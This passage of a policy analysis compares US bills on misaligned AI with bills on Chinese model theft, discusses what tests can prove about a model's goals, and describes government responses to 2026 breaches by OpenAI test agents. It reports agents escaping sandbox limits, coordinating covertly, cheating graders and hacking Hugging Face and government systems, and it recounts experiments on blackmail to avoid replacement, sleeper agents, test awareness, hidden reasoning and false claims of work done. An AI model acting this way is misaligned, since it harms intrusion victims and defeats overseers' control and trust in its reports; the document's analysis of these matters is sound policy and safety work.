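The oldest of the main bills on misaligned AI is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025, more than six months before H.R. 8283. It would set up a programme at the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and would bar the release of a model whose developer refused to take part. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

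Two more bills followed on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

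In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials had therefore stopped American models with a power meant to control what goes abroad.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is more elaborate. Its five original cosponsors included Florida Republican Scott Franklin and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee published safety frameworks, annual audits and incident reports,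 and the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent assessor, which would report at least every six months.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, initially for 45 days. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day. California's law does not give state officials the power to issue such orders.

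State law was an obstacle from the start. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill still blocked new state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was asking for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

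By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was also planning to introduce an AI kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a ban on superintelligence. Senators did not expect any of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The House was slow with AI bills generally. Its committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

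Two stronger proposals appeared in early December, and Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That liability rule would address misalignment directly, and a victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

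| Measure | Aimed at | Sponsors | Committee action | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Chinese copying | Huizenga (R), Moolenaar (R) | Approved 43–0, 22 April 2026 | Not passed by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Chinese copying | Harrigan (R), Whitesides (D) | None when announced | Announced October 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers' models | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee | Sponsors seeking a vote, September 2026 |
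| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers' models | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | None by early August | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers' models | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and others | None by late August | Trahan's revised version out by December; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developers' models | Schiff (D) | None when introduced | Introduced around the start of December 2026 |
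| SAFE AI Act | Developers' models | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | None; not yet introduced | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

Measures on misaligned AI have at least as much bipartisan sponsorship as those on Chinese copying. Only Republicans introduced H.R. 8283, which addresses Chinese copying, while four of the five measures on developers' models have backers from both parties. But H.R. 8283 fared differently after introduction, reaching a committee vote in a week with unanimous support from Democrats.

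Timing explains some of this. The July bills arrived just before the August recess and an election campaign, though that doesn't apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. H.R. 8283 also requires little of American AI companies and protects their commercial interests, while the FRONTIER Act would expose them to heavy fines. But cost to American business can't be the whole explanation, because the Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the chip bills by wide margins, even though they would reduce American exporters' sales.

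The sponsors of the other bills also disagreed for most of the year about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte chose Commerce. By contrast, a bill on Chinese technology theft clearly belongs under export control and sanctions law. The December proposals agree on Commerce, which is progress, but it came late. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

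### What voters want

Voters do not seem to be holding Congress back. Lieu's office quotes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The bill's sponsors chose that figure to promote it, and few people would oppose an off switch when the question mentions no trade-off. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project did include one, and 80 per cent of Americans preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

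Public opinion on China is also lopsided, though milder than the language in Congress. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans viewed China unfavourably, but only a third called it an enemy. None of these polls measures how many people would change their vote over either issue, which matters more to legislators than a large majority they can ignore without losing votes.

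Some supporters of the distillation bills present them as safety measures. Whitesides told Johnson that every month of keeping China from stealing American progress "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Hansen begins with the Hugging Face break-in, asks how to keep AI under human control, and recommends H.R. 8283 as a first step. The argument has some force, since a developer with a comfortable lead can more easily delay a release. But H.R. 8283 would not make developers spend the extra time on safety, and the lead may be short. Harrigan estimates it at six to 12 months, and the November report concludes that even six months is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity.

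A bill that Whitesides introduced in July with the Ohio Republican Bob Latta makes the connection more directly. Schiff and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks have a companion bill in the Senate. According to Steptoe, the legislation would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they share information about security risks or agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model. The same exemption could help companies share information about Chinese account networks and hold back a model that none of them could control.

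## What can be proved about a theft and about a model's goals

Officials need evidence before they can sanction a Chinese laboratory or suspend an American model. After a theft, investigators try to establish what somebody took, how, and for whom. When a model misbehaves, its developer may already have a full record of what it did. It is harder to establish why the model did it, which matters because the cause affects what the model will do next.

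### The evidence against Linwei Ding

The Ding case shows how much investigators can establish once a company notices a theft. Google detected the copying, reported it and testified, according to The Next Web. Prosecutors used the record of uploads together with evidence of Ding's contacts and plans. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was secretly involved with two Chinese companies while still at Google and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

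Ding also put some of his aims in writing. In his late 2023 application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. But when Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

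Prosecutors used logs, files, business contacts and Ding's own statements to prove the theft and his intent to benefit himself and his company. The same evidence was not enough to prove that he also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

### Attribution with a stated confidence

Intelligence agencies rarely have to convince a jury when they attribute a cyberattack. They may attribute it to a machine, to the person operating it or to the party ultimately responsible, and governments usually care most about the last. Lin (2016) explains in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that analysts combine technical forensics with human sources, intercepted signals, history and geopolitics. Some factual doubt remains at all three levels, but the attacker cannot be sure of staying hidden.

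American analysts follow common rules for expressing that doubt. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each term for likelihood a numerical range. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certainly", the phrase ODNI used in March about foreign hackers continuing their operations, means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also consider other explanations and the possibility that a source is deceiving them.

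A company can work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the three Chinese campaigns "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from partners who had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

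This is good evidence, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic described its indicators without publishing the logs, and it competes with the firms it accused. Governments are often no more open. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a German study of governments' public accusations, found that only some of them mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence.

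"High confidence" is also a loosely defined term. The National Intelligence University (2024) reviewed the term's history in a paper finished in 2019 and released by ODNI five years later. A 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies mostly agreed on "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria, and most assessments seemed to default to "moderate".

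### Thefts that nobody finds

Investigators can attribute an attack only if somebody has noticed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company might suffer a break-in that the public never hears about, and RAND's interviewees said the same of most top-end state attacks. Brundage is still fairly optimistic about protecting weights, partly because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to it, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its data centre and review any unusual transfer.

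There appears to be no publicly proven case of a spy or intruder stealing a frontier model's weights. The documents Ding took did not include weights. The nearest cases are leaks. Meta's LLaMA weights spread online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model. Nobody has shown that a foreign intelligence service was behind either leak.

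Officials who worry about the theft of model weights are therefore relying on an inference from other thefts, though a sound one. Chinese hackers once took millions of security clearance applications from the Office of Personnel Management, and an intelligence service that could do that would plausibly want a frontier model too.

Distillation leaves more evidence, though a single request may look normal. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and thousands of customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

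Distillation is often legitimate, so signs of it do not by themselves prove abuse. LawAI, a legal research organisation, mentions that some of the Chinese campaigns also used prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, which is a further sign of abuse. Even when copying is clear, it may be unclear how much it contributed to the finished product. As of early 2025, Brundage had not seen conclusive proof that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1.

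Forensic methods are improving. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test whether a suspect model learned from a particular teacher. They train two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on correct answers. They measure how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning and check which set it resembles. In a preliminary trial, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2 per cent, meaning it should wrongly flag about one independent model in 50. The models were small, and an auditor may not be able to take the same measurements on a closed commercial model.

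### What an official learns from a passed test

Engineers could at least look for faults in the code of older military software. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. CNAS cites that failure as one of several that led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional programs because engineers can trace their rules. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from as many as trillions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet reliably determine its goals from them.

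Testers have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose a model reports its own mistakes throughout a test. It may have learned to be honest, it may have learned that graders reward it for doing so, or it may have worked out that it is being tested. It would get the same marks in all three cases, and its behaviour would differ only once the grading stopped.

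A small calculation shows how little a pass may be worth. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned. The model then passes a test that every aligned model would pass and that a misaligned one would pass 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned, and 180 of those would pass along with all 800 aligned ones. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives:

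chance of misalignment after a pass = 180 ÷ (180 + 800) ≈ 18 per cent

The official started at 20 per cent and has learned very little. A failure would prove that a model is misaligned, since only misaligned models fail in this example, but just 20 models in 1,000 would fail.

More tests help if they are independent. If each new test had its own one-in-ten chance of catching a misaligned model, ten passes in a row would bring the estimate down to about 8 per cent. But if the 180 models passed because they can recognise a test, they will pass all ten, and the estimate will stay at 18 per cent.

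Evidence of theft can be much stronger. Suppose investigators think there is a 5 per cent chance that an employee stole a file, and then find a copy in his personal cloud account. If nine in ten thieves would leave such a copy, and only one in 1,000 innocent employees would have one, the chance rises to 98 per cent. But if the best foreign services escape detection 90 per cent of the time, a company with a clean security log has learned about as little as the official did from the passed test.

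Nobody knows the true figure for either spies or models. Researchers can partly get round this by building misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared. According to CNAS, the models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The researchers knew the tests had missed this behaviour because they had planted it. Nobody yet knows how often the same tests would miss a fault that arose by itself.

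### The blackmail experiment

The best-known attempt to provoke misalignment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. Researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model could read and send email and was instructed to serve American interests. It learned from the messages that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

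The researchers ran this scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Nearly every email in the inbox served the plot, and a model trained on fiction might just have continued the story. The researchers conceded part of this. They had deliberately left the model few acceptable options, and they agreed that a real deployment was unlikely to present so many cues at once.

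CNAS accepts the criticism as reasonable and notes that misbehaviour in real use had so far been milder than in experiments. It replies that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what a developer can promise about more ordinary scenarios. CNAS is right about what developers can promise, but the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a model at work would blackmail anyone, and officials who quote it that way are misusing it.

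Another result from the same study counts against the idea that the models were only playing along. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it had been acting out an obvious fiction, blackmail should have been more common in the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

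CNAS also cites less dramatic evidence. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations resembling those of its real users and compared its answers with its written reasoning. The model sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it hadn't, even though its reasoning showed that these claims were false. For an investigator, such reasoning is close to a suspect's private notes.

### Models that recognise a test

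Behavioural tests are unreliable if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. CNAS reports that the model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this awareness, so at least some of its good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test.

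The problem continued in 2026. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release that February and saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This decision is more informative than another percentage would be, because it shows that a specialist evaluator put little weight on its own favourable results. A later percentage would also not be directly comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent, since developers revise their tests from one model to the next.

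Models also make some of these remarks where people can read them. A future model might draw the same conclusion without writing it down. A drop in the rate of such remarks could then mean either that the tests had become more realistic or that the model was writing down its conclusion less often.

### A security think tank accepts the evidence

The March 2026 CNAS paper matters here because it is written for defence and intelligence officials. It treats the blackmail experiment, the sleeper agents and the figures on test awareness as reasons to change how agencies buy and test models. Its central claim is that the main limit on military AI is shifting from what models can do to whether anyone can trust them. A model that analyses intelligence well becomes more useful with access to more data, but an agency can safely grant that access only if it trusts the model.

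CNAS thinks the risk of misalignment may be higher in national security work than elsewhere. War produces situations that no training run covered, and adversaries will try to create more of them. Agencies also need models that keep secrets and sometimes deceive an enemy, but developers have mostly trained models to be open and honest. A model for this work has to learn to deceive when authorised without also deceiving its own operators.

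Several of the paper's recommendations are based on the premise that testing alone cannot establish a model's goals. The paper recommends that agencies support cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, and that they consider buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's. Both measures provide evidence that the model being examined does not control.

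The paper is weaker evidence that the security establishment as a whole is persuaded. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the conclusions belong to the paper's three authors. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, supported the work. The acknowledgements include Matteo Pistillo, lead author of the memo on models as insiders, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The paper does show that it is possible to present this evidence in security officials' own terms without first persuading them that machines have minds.

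### Real differences in proof, and habit

Espionage is more legible to security institutions partly because a theft is easier to prove than a model's goals. A theft is a past event, and investigators can check a finding of theft against records that the thief did not control. A claim about a model's goals is partly a prediction about how it would behave in situations that nobody has tested. The only models with known goals that researchers can compare it with are ones they have trained to misbehave.

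Intelligence agencies routinely forecast hidden intentions, and ODNI's rules already cover uncertain judgements, rival explanations and deceptive sources. The format doesn't require a foreign adversary, so an assessor could use it for a model: "This model is unlikely to conceal a failed task from its operators. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the model identified most of our tests as tests." Under those rules, "unlikely" means a 20 to 45 per cent chance of concealment, which should worry any agency about to connect the model to its email.

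Habit has more influence on which question officials ask first. If they ask what a model did, the evidence may be better than in most theft cases, because a developer can log every command its agent runs. If they insist on knowing everything the model wanted, they set a standard that prosecutors only partly met for Ding. He had described his plans to investors and to a Chinese government programme, and his theft convictions stood even though prosecutors didn't fully meet that standard.

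Officials have not held weight theft to such a strict standard. Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance against it based on what foreign intelligence services had done elsewhere, although no case had been publicly proven. Experiments on misaligned models and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 support a similar inference about what other agents might do. When developers have already recorded misaligned conduct, officials therefore ask for stronger proof than they do for theft mostly out of habit. What a model would do with more power and less supervision remains uncertain, and a new reporting form would not change that.

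Security officials have good reason to be wary of strong conclusions about hidden intentions and capabilities. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons. That failure is a reason to admit low confidence when the evidence is thin, including when a developer says its model is safe.

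## How governments responded when AI agents broke into systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, so officials no longer had to judge misalignment from laboratory experiments alone. The break-in is a useful test of the argument about legibility. If the main obstacle to acting on misalignment was that officials had no category for it, we would expect them to have either given it higher priority after the break-in or treated the case as something they already handled, such as hacking.

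### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

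OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, give the main dates:

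- 12 May: During training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others began using the service as a message board.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed around this time.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but OpenAI let the test continue.
- 4 July: The shared service failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days, and the agents soon had a new message board.
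- 11 July: Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.
- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and some private data. They also copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, cites figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showing that 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 took part in the attack.

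OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. But Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, by which time the FBI already knew of the intrusion (summarised in Paganini, 2026). OpenAI replied that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. Its August timeline puts the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, which fits the Reuters account.

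### OpenAI blamed both alignment and security

In July OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to Otto's summary, its technical report of 26 August concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

OpenAI identified four kinds of misalignment: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Training had probably encouraged the cheating. The company found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them.

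The test made this worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra hacking could not raise their scores.

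Some agents withdrew, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". But none of them alerted a human, according to Casar (2026), a letter to OpenAI from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

OpenAI monitors models' written reasoning elsewhere but had not done so in this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. These results make a good case for better safeguards, but they show how the model behaves while the controls are in place, not that OpenAI had corrected what it learned in training.

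Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, told Muncaster that people were to blame because they had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and carried on after the warnings. In Deborah Stone's terms, he turns an accident into a story of carelessness, with a company to hold responsible. He has a point, but carelessness explains only why nobody stopped the agents, not why they attacked.

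### Government systems in Australia and the United States

In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also reached government systems. In June, one had broken into the Medicare Statistics Portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Hollingworth adds that agents may have compromised three other Australian government systems.

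On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had read public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and accessed Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen non-public SEC information or changed anything on the SEC sites. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that the agents also tried to hack an Education Department website.

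These cases differ in seriousness. The word "infiltrated" in the title of Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) is stronger than OpenAI's account of the SEC visits supports, because anyone may read a public page. The attempt on the Education Department's site is closer to what happened at Hugging Face, although OpenAI reported only an attempt. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US agencies.

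Australia's government learned of the June breach about three months after it happened. The American disclosure came two months after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach, and three weeks after Casar complained that the company would not say whether it had told any government agency about that breach.

### Security agencies dealt with a hacker

The FBI first heard about an ordinary computer intrusion, with a victim, logs and an unknown culprit, so it could open a file without a theory of misalignment. The case became harder to classify once OpenAI came forward, because hacking law requires a person who knew about the unauthorised access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The FBI declined to comment, so its view of the case since OpenAI came forward is not public (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented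 cyber incident'?*).

Many security specialists also treated the agents as a new kind of intruder. One expert in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) called an agent "just a fast hacker". David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told the same outlet that the response still came down to basic security practices. This is sensible for defenders, since a patched server is harder for both people and agents to break into. Nextgov/FCW also reported that the head of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told vendors to stay out of government if they are slow to fix flaws.

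Before the breach, the cyber agency CISA and its partners had issued guidance on AI agents that listed "behavioral misalignment" as a cybersecurity risk, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. In its own bulletin, CISA advised organisations to manage these risks within their existing cybersecurity frameworks and to restrict what agents can reach. This advice would help contain a misaligned agent, but it is not binding, and organisations can follow it without finding out why an agent misbehaved.

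On 27 August, the day after OpenAI's report, CISA added two software flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Forkast, a news site, treated this as the first official acknowledgement that AI agents were behind such attacks. The listing is weak evidence for that, because CISA routinely lists flaws whether a person or a program exploited them.

CISA was also short of people. It had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and President Trump's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The acting director had recently told staff, however, that the agency planned to hire. A source told Axios that Trump associated CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA was not protected from this political grievance even though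 its job, stopping hackers, is about as legible as a government task can be.

### The White House and the testing offices

The White House first responded publicly by saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, as well as legislators from both parties (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). He had just said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

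The administration could deal with the agents' hacking ability under the June order. Officials completed the order's secret testing framework less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The September accord came closer to addressing the agents' misalignment, but it left companies to police themselves.

CAISI would be a natural office to investigate why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI's August account credits the security company CrowdStrike with helping to check its findings, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, with investigating alignment. It does not mention CAISI, though CAISI may have worked on the case privately.

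On 28 July, monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's closest foreign counterpart, detected unusual data transfers during tests involving OpenAI's models. Staff stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. By contrast, an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but agents were still breaking into systems in July. The institute had a slight advantage, because by 28 July every tester knew what to watch for. Still, the incident shows that a government office can respond quickly to a misbehaving model when it runs the test and holds the logs.

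### Members of Congress asked about the models

Casar first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. The company replied on 31 August, and two days later he called the reply insufficient. He asked again how often models had obtained unauthorised internet access, what instructions and scoring incentives they had received, and whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency. He also asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.

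In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal, who was behind the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime" (Blumenthal 2026). But he spent more of the letter on whether anyone could still monitor the models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, by Blumenthal's account, had disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. He asked why the company had released such a model weeks after the breach, and called for mandatory independent audits.

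Both men also objected to the limits on the outside investigation. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, said they had data for only one week. By either account, the investigators could not study how the message board began in May.

These are good questions about misalignment, and neither man needed a new statute to ask them. Casar's request for the scoring incentives, for instance, addresses why the agents cheated. But they could not make OpenAI answer, because a letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would give officials stronger powers.

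### Consumer protection and late notice

State officials demanded records sooner than federal regulators. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking for more details. On 24 August Alabama opened an investigation, citing concern about how AI companies control powerful systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, which is legally enforceable, unlike the earlier letter.

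The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also begun an inquiry that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

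The FTC may therefore obtain records that OpenAI would not give Casar, but its lawyers have to use them to make a case about unfair or deceptive practices. A deception charge would be easier to bring against a company that advertised its models as safe while its staff were watching them escape than against one that had warned everyone, even if both companies' models were equally misaligned. The FTC could still argue that the conduct was unfair, although the obvious victim of the July breach was another AI company rather than a consumer. Even so, Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models, so a consumer protection case could influence alignment indirectly.

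Australia complained mainly that it was told late. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He would have had the same complaint if a careless contractor had broken into the portal. A duty to report is relatively easy to write into law because an official can check who knew what and when, but it doesn't guarantee a fast response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays inside the Australian government too. By November, according to the same magazine, Australia was planning stricter controls on AI.

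### What officials left to OpenAI

The offices that could demand records were mostly investigating something other than the models' goals.

| Office | Treated the events mainly as | Power to demand OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | A cyber intrusion | Strong, in a criminal investigation |
| CISA | A cyber intrusion | Limited |
| White House | A cyber incident, then a matter for self-regulation | None of its own |
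| CAISI | No public position | None; it tests by agreement |
| Congress | A possible crime and a problem with the models | Only through a committee subpoena |
| FTC | A consumer protection matter | Strong, and it has used it |
| Australian government | A failure to notify | Some, but harder to use against a company abroad |

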